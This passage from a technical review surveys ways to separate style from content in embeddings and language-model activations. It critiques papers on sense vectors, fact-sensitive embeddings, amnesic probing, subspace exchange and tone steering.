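where *c*(*x*ⱼ)ₗ is sense vector *l* of the token at position *j*, and αₗᵢⱼ is its weight. In the simplest version, the sentence embedding is the average of these outputs. Because the outputs are plain sums, a researcher can say exactly how much each of the eight senses contributes to an embedding, and can leave one out.

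A researcher can't apply this design to an existing embedding. Anand and colleagues started from the weights of ModernBERT, a recent variant of BERT, added the new components, and continued pre-training on web text. They then trained the model on triplets from *StyleDistance*, from Wegmann and colleagues, or from both. They also put an ordinary BERT-style encoder through the same stages, which makes this one of the better-controlled comparisons among these methods.

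With the synthetic triplets, the best version scored 38.3% on identifying which of many styles a sentence had, compared with 31.6% for the ordinary encoder. It also scored higher on distinguishing the two sides of each style contrast, with 92.8% against 91.5%. The ordinary encoder was slightly better at recognising whether two texts had the same author. Splitting the embedding into senses therefore sometimes improved accuracy and otherwise reduced it only slightly.

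The results with the Reddit triplets alone were much worse. On the style contrasts, the ordinary encoder scored 27.5%, and the versions with senses scored between 6.7% and 8.0%. Anand and colleagues suggest that the ordinary encoder scored higher because it used content as a clue to style, but this is hard to accept. Scores so far below 50% suggest that shared content points to the wrong answer in this test, as it does in Wegmann and colleagues' original task. Relying on content would then lower the score.

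Anand and colleagues assigned each sense a theme, such as expressive tone or spelling, and tested the assignment by leaving senses out. For each style, they measured the average cosine distance between the sentences that have a feature and the centre of those that lack it. Removing a sense that holds a style should shrink that style's distance and leave the distances for other styles unchanged. The first two columns of figures below are ratios of their published average distances, and the last column is their own average of the percentage changes for the other styles.

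| Theme of the removed sense | Fall in distance, matching styles (%) | Fall in distance, other styles (%) | Other styles, average of percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface markers such as emojis | 43 | 31 | 1.2 |
| Capitals and visual style | 56 | 36 | 15.2 |
| Expressive tone | 45 | 27 | −2.2 |
| Misspelling and lower case | 65 | 22 | −4.3 |
| Function words | 50 | 41 | 7.7 |
| Active voice and contractions | 27 | 40 | 8.7 |
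| Pronouns and verbs | 26 | 33 | −10.7 |
| Determiners and certainty | 7 | 29 | −2.6 |

An average of percentages can hide large changes, so the small percentages in the last column are weak evidence for the conclusion Anand and colleagues draw from them, that the edits are local. If one style's distance falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the 50% fall and 50% rise cancel out, although the average distance has dropped by nearly 40%. Measured by average distance, removing any sense substantially affected the other styles, and for three of the eight senses it affected them more than the styles that the sense was supposed to hold.

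Probes on the individual senses support the same conclusion. They could detect formality from every sense, with scores between 0.74 and 0.82. The sense named for misspelling and lower case scored 0.84 on recognising lower-case sentences, while five other senses scored above 0.96. The eight senses are separate vectors, but their information overlaps a good deal, and none of them is a content part. The design makes it easy to inspect or remove a sense, but a researcher still has to find out what information it holds.

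### An embedding that responds to facts

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) addresses content, using harder candidates than the unrelated sentences in an ordinary paraphrase-matching task. Each text has a rewrite that keeps the facts in a very different style and a near-copy that changes one fact. In one example, the original reports on charged particles moving outside a magnesium surface. The near-copy replaces "magnesium" with "beryllium", while the rewrite keeps "magnesium" but begins "In this highly detailed scientific work".

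A Mistral language model wrote a faithful rewrite and a near-copy of each of about 83,000 texts, including encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts and short stories. Adeola then fine-tuned all the weights of F2LLM-v2-80M, an embedding model with 80 million parameters. The loss is the negative log probability of picking the faithful rewrite from candidates that also include the near-copy and both versions of the other texts in the batch. The method needs no style labels, because the style can vary in any way as long as the facts stay the same.

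| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewrite ranked above altered near-copy (%) | 0.42 | 29.37 |
| Average similarity of original and faithful rewrite | 0.827 | 0.982 |
| Average similarity of original and altered near-copy | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| Average similarity of the same content in different styles | 0.791 | 0.956 |
| Precision in retrieving the same content across styles (%) | 98.84 | 88.36 |
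| Average similarity of contradictory sentences | 0.299 | 0.804 |

The first row shows how strongly an ordinary embedding favours wording over facts. Before training, the altered near-copy was closer in 99.58% of cases. Training shifted the comparison towards facts for 98.5% of the test texts, but the near-copy was still closer about 70% of the time.

The last two rows make the higher similarity across styles weaker evidence of independence from style. The similarity of contradictory sentences also rose, from 0.299 to 0.804, so the training moved texts closer together in general. Retrieval across styles, which depends on how close a text is to its restyled versions compared with other texts, got worse. Adeola doesn't test whether a probe can recover the style from the new embedding, so some of it may well remain.

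The model also tends to give faithful summaries low similarity scores, because it learned from rewrites that keep every fact, and summaries omit some. The correlation between its scores and experts' ratings of factual consistency in summaries fell from 0.21 to 0.02. Yet a summary of a football article that invented claims about drug use still scored 0.89, apparently because it named the right people.

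A model could also use length as a shortcut by learning to favour longer texts, since the faithful rewrites average 574 words while the near-copies, like the originals, average 116. Adeola found almost no relation between success and how much longer a rewrite was, which is somewhat reassuring. But every comparison still compares a wordy text with a short one, and nobody checked by hand that the rewrites kept all the facts. A version with rewrites of equal length would provide better training data for a content part, and GYAFC's short pairs would be an obvious place to add altered near-copies.

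### Choosing a method

None of these papers tests all the methods on the same data, so the table below lists when each method is suitable instead of ranking them. It includes linear erasure, which edits a finished vector, for cases where the only aim is to remove information about a label. For any method, using the four probes to test each part for style and content is the quickest way to make the results comparable with others.

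| Data available | Purpose | Method to try | What happens to the pre-trained weights | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parallel corpus, or style labels and some stand-in for content | Both parts, in a short vector | Multi-task and adversarial losses | They change if the encoder is fine-tuned | The adversary falls behind and style stays in the content part |
| Triplets, or correlated labels for both properties | Both parts, from the original weights | Masks, as in Zhang and colleagues | They keep their values, but many switch off | Leakage remains, and the advantage may vanish on balanced data |
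| Style labels only | Both parts, especially for rewriting text | The dependence penalty of Cheng and colleagues | Untested, since the encoder was a small recurrent network | The bound is only as good as the network that estimates it |
| No paired text, but a language model that can write pairs | Searching or comparing by style | *StyleDistance* | They stay fixed, with a small trained correction added | There is no content part, and unlisted styles do less well |
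| Style triplets and the means for further pre-training | Inspecting and removing pieces of a style embedding | The sense vectors of Anand and colleagues | They change, inside a new architecture | The pieces overlap in what they hold |
| Texts with faithful rewrites and altered near-copies | Checking whether a restyled text keeps its facts | The triplets of Adeola | All of them change | Near-copies still win most comparisons, and summaries score badly |
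| Style labels and a finished embedding | Removing a style label from the vector | Linear erasure | They stay fixed | A non-linear probe may recover the label, and there is no style part |

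## What a split shows about the pre-trained model

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes BERT with adversarial losses, and the style part of the embedding then predicts formality while the content part doesn't. This split doesn't strictly establish that BERT's original embeddings contained information about both style and content, that the two already lay in separate directions, or that the pre-trained model uses them separately when it predicts words. The encoder still reads the whole sentence during fine-tuning, so it could have learned then to recognise formality and store it apart from everything else.

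### What the embedding held before training

A researcher can find out what the original embedding contained by training a probe on BERT's vectors before changing them. But a good score may have little to do with what BERT learned in pre-training. A copy of BERT with random weights also gives every word its own vector, so a probe trained on that copy can still learn to associate words such as "gotta" with informality. If this probe scores nearly as well as the one trained on BERT, pre-training contributed little to the score.

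The accuracies in this table are invented. They are for predicting formality and topic labels, where guessing would score 50%. In the frozen rows, training changed only the linear heads that produce the two parts.

| Encoder | Formality from the whole vector (%) | Formality from the content part (%) | Topic from the content part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, frozen, with linear heads | 88 | 70 | 86 |
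| BERT, fine-tuned | 93 | 58 | 90 |
| Random weights, frozen, with linear heads | 74 | 64 | 70 |
| Random weights, trained with the same losses | 85 | 60 | 82 |

A probe for formality beats guessing by 38 points on the untouched BERT vector and by 24 points on the random encoder's vector. On the content part of the frozen BERT vector, a probe still beats guessing by 20 points, which fine-tuning reduces to 8. BERT's vectors were therefore partly separable before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning produced much of the separation. An encoder trained from random weights ends up almost as well separated, so a reader who saw only the row for fine-tuned BERT could credit pre-training with a split that the losses can produce without it.

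Running the same probes before and after training also reveals unintended changes. In the tweets Zhang and colleagues studied, ordinary fine-tuning made the writer's race much easier to recover from the embeddings. Liu and colleagues' Bible classifiers gradually lost information about content, even though training did not penalize them for keeping it.

### Directions that were already separate

Training linear heads on a frozen encoder gives the most direct evidence that the pre-trained model already separated style from content, because the heads can only keep or discard directions that the embedding already has. How well the heads can split the two depends on the angle between the style and content directions. Suppose two directions of length 1 track formality and topic, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. Removing the formality direction leaves a topic direction of length √(1 − 0.8²) =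 0.6, so the topic signal shrinks by 40% while the noise in other directions stays the same. If the two directions were at right angles, the topic signal would not shrink.

LEACE's edit of BERT's vectors for biographies was a test of this kind. It hid gender from linear probes with little loss of accuracy in predicting professions, so those two properties lay in largely separate directions. Dave's fine-tuned split doesn't provide the same evidence for style. A failure with linear heads would not rule out a separation, because style and content could be separable in some non-linear way.

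Masking fixed weights falls between freezing the model and fine-tuning it. Zhang and colleagues present masks as a way to identify subnetworks that already exist in the pre-trained model. A mask can only keep a weight or switch it off, so a split found by masking is better evidence than a fine-tuned one that the pre-trained model already separated style from content. But switching weights off can still create a separation. If one number in a layer's output is *s* + *c*, where *s* is a style value and *c* is a content value, switching off the weight that carries *c* leaves *s* alone. The unmasked network never produces *s* alone at that point.

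The masks show that the upper layers could compute separate style and content parts from what the middle layers provide, but not that these parts were already separate in BERT's own output. Because the masks can choose among so many weights, a researcher should also learn masks for a network with random weights. If those masks separate style from content about as well, the separation comes from choosing which weights to keep, not from anything BERT had learned.

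### Removing a property and watching the predictions

BERT may not use everything that a probe can read from its vectors. To find out what it uses, a researcher has to change the vectors and see whether BERT's predictions change. The researcher has to edit the individual token vectors, because BERT never computes their average when it predicts words. Removing a direction from every token's vector also removes it from their average, so a direction found in sentence embeddings is easy to test this way.

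In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made such edits to BERT with INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues' method of repeated linear erasure. They removed one grammatical property at a time from the last layer's token vectors, then passed the edited vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words. In the experiment below, BERT's input included the word to be predicted, so BERT predicted it correctly about 94% of the time before the edit.

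| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label (%) | Word prediction after removing random directions (%) | Word prediction after removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Basic part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
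| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe could detect where phrases start and end much better than guessing, but removing that information slightly improved word prediction. Removing the basic part of speech lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. This control is essential because, for grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and random removal on that scale did nearly as much damage. So Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that BERT needs those relations is much less secure than their conclusion about parts of speech.

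Probe accuracy reportedly had almost no correlation with the damage across the six properties. Six are too few to estimate a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a high probe score doesn't mean the model uses the property.

Even that result depends on the setting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as BERT's pre-training does, accuracy was 57.7% before any removal. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than the drop from random removal. Further tests suggested that the middle layers use phrase boundaries more, so testing only the last layer can miss the effect of these boundaries.

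A second control checks whether the edit removed more than intended. Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the edited model and trained its final step to use them. For most properties, accuracy returned to at least its original level, so the missing labels could explain the drop. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that the edit had removed other information too.

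The same procedure would work for formality. In "You have to ___ both sides of the story", BERT should rate "consider" somewhat more likely than "see" because the rest of the sentence is fairly formal. If the model uses formality, removing it from the vector for the blank should narrow that gap while leaving both words more likely than "eat". The researcher would test many such blanks and compare the effect with that of random removals of the same size. Average accuracy could hide the effect, as it partly did for parts of speech. With the word hidden, removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy by 74 points on conjunctions and 66 on determiners such as "the", but only 9 on nouns.

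Elazar and colleagues warn that the linear information INLP removes may not be all the information a model has about a property. In some cases, a probe on a later layer scored higher after the edit. So if someone removed formality and saw no change, BERT might still have been using a non-linear trace of it.

### Exchanging a part between two sentences

Deleting the style part of an embedding can show that a model relies on style, but not that it uses style separately from content. To test for separate use, a researcher can swap the style parts of two sentences' embeddings and check that only the style of the output changes, then do the same with the content parts.

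Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, describe a convenient way to make the exchange. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the model's vectors for two inputs at the same layer and position, and let **R** be a matrix that rotates the space without stretching it. The procedure is:

1. Compute **R***h*₁ and **R***h*₂, and divide each into the same groups of numbers.
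2. Replace one group in **R***h*₁ with the matching group from **R***h*₂.
3. Rotate the result back by multiplying it by the transpose of **R**.
4. Let the model finish its calculation from the new vector, and compare the output with the original.

To test the style group, a researcher could insert the one from "However, I do believe it to be punk" into "Gotta see both sides of the story". The predicted words should become more formal but still suit a sentence about hearing people out. If "punk" or "music" becomes more likely, the style group also carries content. Inserting the style group from another informal sentence should change the predictions very little.

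Exchanging parts is better than deleting them in one respect, because every number in the new vector comes from a real sentence, though the combination may still never occur in the model. The exchange also needs a split that the researcher can reverse. Projection heads with 8 and 128 outputs discard most of BERT's 768 dimensions, so the edited parts can't be put back into the model. A rotation of the original space, such as **R**, can be reversed.

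### Parts that nobody labelled

In all the tests so far, a person has decided in advance to look for style and content. Huang and Hahn instead use the model's activations to determine the groups of numbers. They assume a model has something like variables, each of which takes one value at a time. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "under". When a group holds a single variable, its vectors cluster around that variable's few typical values, but when it mixes two variables, the vectors are more spread out because they have to cover the combinations of both.

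Their method therefore trains **R** to minimise the distance from each vector to its nearest neighbour within each group. It starts with small groups of equal size and merges two whenever their mutual information stays above a threshold. This needs no labels, but it relies on the assumption about variables. If style and content followed independent bell curves, as in the example that illustrates Locatello and colleagues' theorem, every rotation would give the same average distances, so minimising them would not favour any of the rotations.

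Huang and Hahn tested the groups on GPT-2 Small, an early text-generating model whose workings earlier research had partly traced. In one test, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favour numbers above 32. They replaced the values in one group of dimensions at a time with those from the same sentence with 1701 as the starting year. Replacing one group of 64 dimensions lowered the total probability of the valid years by 29.7 percentage points. Replacing the next most important group lowered it by 5.4 points, and none of the other 11 lowered it by more than 2.

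They summarised five such tests with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every group has the same effect and close to 1 when a single group has nearly all of it. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random rotation. The 0.71 is slightly inflated because they chose the best of 24 settings using the same tests, but 22 of the 24 scored above 0.56.

An experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model, came closer to showing separate use. After the false statement "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", the model can complete a second mention of Planck's prize by copying "Literature" from the text or by recalling "Physics" from training. Exchanging one group interfered with recall but not with copying, and exchanging another group had the opposite effect. An exchange experiment on style and content should look for the same pattern.

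To interpret the groups, Huang and Hahn searched about 1.2 million activations for those most similar to a chosen one and read the texts they came from. These are their findings for two layers of GPT-2 Small:

| What the group tracks | Groups after the fifth layer | Groups after the tenth layer |
|---|---|---|
| The current token or local context | 5 | 5 |
| The previous token | 1 | 0 |
| Repetition, or words copied from earlier in the text | 1 | 1 |
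| Position in the text | 1 | 1 |
| Topic or wider context | 1 | 1 |
| The token's grammatical role | 0 | 1 |
| No clear interpretation | 2 | 4 |

After the fifth layer, the groups for the current token and local context take up 512 of the 768 dimensions. No group is labelled as style. One reason may be that the smallest groups have 32 dimensions, and Huang and Hahn acknowledge that a variable with few values, such as sentiment, could occupy a much smaller space. The method also looks for independent groups, and style rarely varies independently of subject in ordinary web text.

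The group labeled "topic" may include some style. One set of similar activations came from detailed technical descriptions of medical or physical processes, and another came from online advertisements and announcements that urge the reader to act. The two sets of texts differ in style as well as topic.

Groups without an interpretation can still be important. In one of them, nearly all the vectors point the same way and differ mainly in length, and Huang and Hahn could not determine what the length represents. A group with the same pattern, found after the ninth layer, had the largest effect of any group in one of the exchange tests. The unsupervised method therefore found a variable that the model uses but nobody has a good name for. A split based on human labels gives each part a name, but the model may have no variable that matches it.

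### Tone in models that generate text

Exchanges and similar edits are easier to judge in models that generate text, because a researcher can read the output. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied tone in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. GPT-4o wrote the study's 3,536 texts about 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. Each event has a good and a bad outcome, and each outcome appears in four tones and in four versions for different audiences.

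For every event and tone, Du and colleagues subtracted the model's vector for the bad outcome from its vector for the good one. The averages of these differences over events pointed in almost the same direction whatever the tone or audience, with cosine similarities of 0.95 or more. But that shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference.

Even without the shared direction, the differences predicted tone better than they did with shuffled labels. This is a problem for the idea that tone and sentiment are separate parts. If the model simply added a tone vector to a sentiment vector, subtracting one text from another with the same tone would cancel the tone. The way these models represent good and bad news therefore varies somewhat with tone. Vocabulary could explain part of this, because a formal complaint and a casual one use different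 words for the same grievance.

To test whether tone directions affect what Llama writes, Du and colleagues asked it for a sentence in one tone while adding the direction for another. They computed each direction by subtracting the average vector over all four tones from the average for one, then removed anything that lay along the shared sentiment direction. The addition was

β × (‖*h*‖ / √*D*) × *a*,

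where *a* is the tone direction with length 1, *h* is the current vector and *D* is the number of dimensions. They set β to 50. Llama's vectors at this size have 4,096 numbers, so the added vector was 50/64, or 78%, as long as the vector it changed.

| Tone in the prompt | Tone added to the activations | Comparisons in which the steered sentence fitted the added tone better |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Casual | 158 of 160 |
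| Casual | Formal | 160 of 160 |
| Restrained | Enthusiastic | 128 of 160 |
| Enthusiastic | Restrained | 118 of 128 |

GPT-4o judged pairs of sentences without knowing which was which. Each pair contained a steered sentence and either one from unmodified Llama or one steered in a random direction, toward a wrong tone, or toward the opposite tone. The random direction is a useful control because steering this strong might disturb the writing whatever its direction. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, gave a similar overall result.

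The steered sentences kept the requested good or bad outcome in 150 of 152 cases. This is encouraging, but it is a coarse test of content, since a sentence could keep the outcome and still change a name or a time. The prompt also stated the event and outcome throughout, and the added vector excluded the sentiment direction by design.

Steering shows that Llama's later layers respond to a tone direction, but not that Llama normally depends on it. When Du and colleagues removed the dimensions that distinguished the tones, 46% to 54% of the tone signal remained, while removing random dimensions left all of it. But they measured this only in the vectors. If Llama still wrote formally on request with those dimensions removed during generation, it would have to be getting the tone from somewhere else.

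### Style where only content should count

These tests can help check programs that should ignore style. For example, a company might sort complaints by urgency with a classifier that reads BERT embeddings. The simplest test, which needs no split, is to submit a formal and an informal version of the same complaint and compare the scores. A split becomes useful when no second version exists, or when the company wants to locate the problem and fix it. The company can replace the style part of each complaint's embedding with the average style part, leave the content part alone, and see which scores change. The result applies only if the split works on the embedding that the classifier reads, not on one from a fine-tuned copy of BERT.

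*It's How You Ask* (2026) uses a related test on language models. It swaps the activations for two gender-associated phrasings, one layer at a time, and measures how much the predicted next-word probabilities change. Swapping a whole layer can show where phrasing matters, but it also carries over any difference in content between the two inputs. With a reliable style part, the test could swap only that part.

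Zhang and colleagues also aimed to expose this kind of reliance, using dialect and toxicity as their example. They tested for leakage and compared error rates for Black and white writers, and found smaller gaps with the masks than with the other methods.

Such a test can still mislead if the style part holds something other than its name suggests. Wegmann and colleagues' clusters depended on apostrophes, and the style part that Wibisono and Wang trained on headlines held mostly grammatical structure. The label "style" can also cover several things. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) had a small Llama model rewrite an author's text with one aspect reversed at a time, such as tone or figurative language. The activation differences for these aspects shared a component but otherwise often conflicted, so simply averaging them cancelled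 part of the style.

Tran and colleagues call the common component an authorship backbone. But every difference is between text in the author's style and a rewrite by the model, so some of what the aspects share could come from the model's own habits rather than the author's, much as GYAFC's formal sentences share the habits of paid workers.

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) found features in Gemma-2-9B-IT that were more active when words such as "fire" and "sick" were slang than when they were literal. Adding these features to the model's activations made its writing less formal in nine languages, including six that the researchers hadn't used to find the features. This is good evidence that the features influence informality, but the slang and literal sentences also differ in other ways. For example, "That movie was straight fire" differs from a sentence about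 a fire in London in both subject and enthusiasm. The researchers note that slang and informality differ, and they consider a strict separation of register from meaning "conceptually ill-posed" because people express register partly through meaning and emotion.

The company with the complaints classifier would have the same problem. If the classifier's scores changed with a style part built from these features, it might be responding to slang, casual grammar or strong feeling. Strong feeling could be a legitimate sign of urgency, so the company would need pairs of complaints that differ in only one of these three ways before deciding what to remove.
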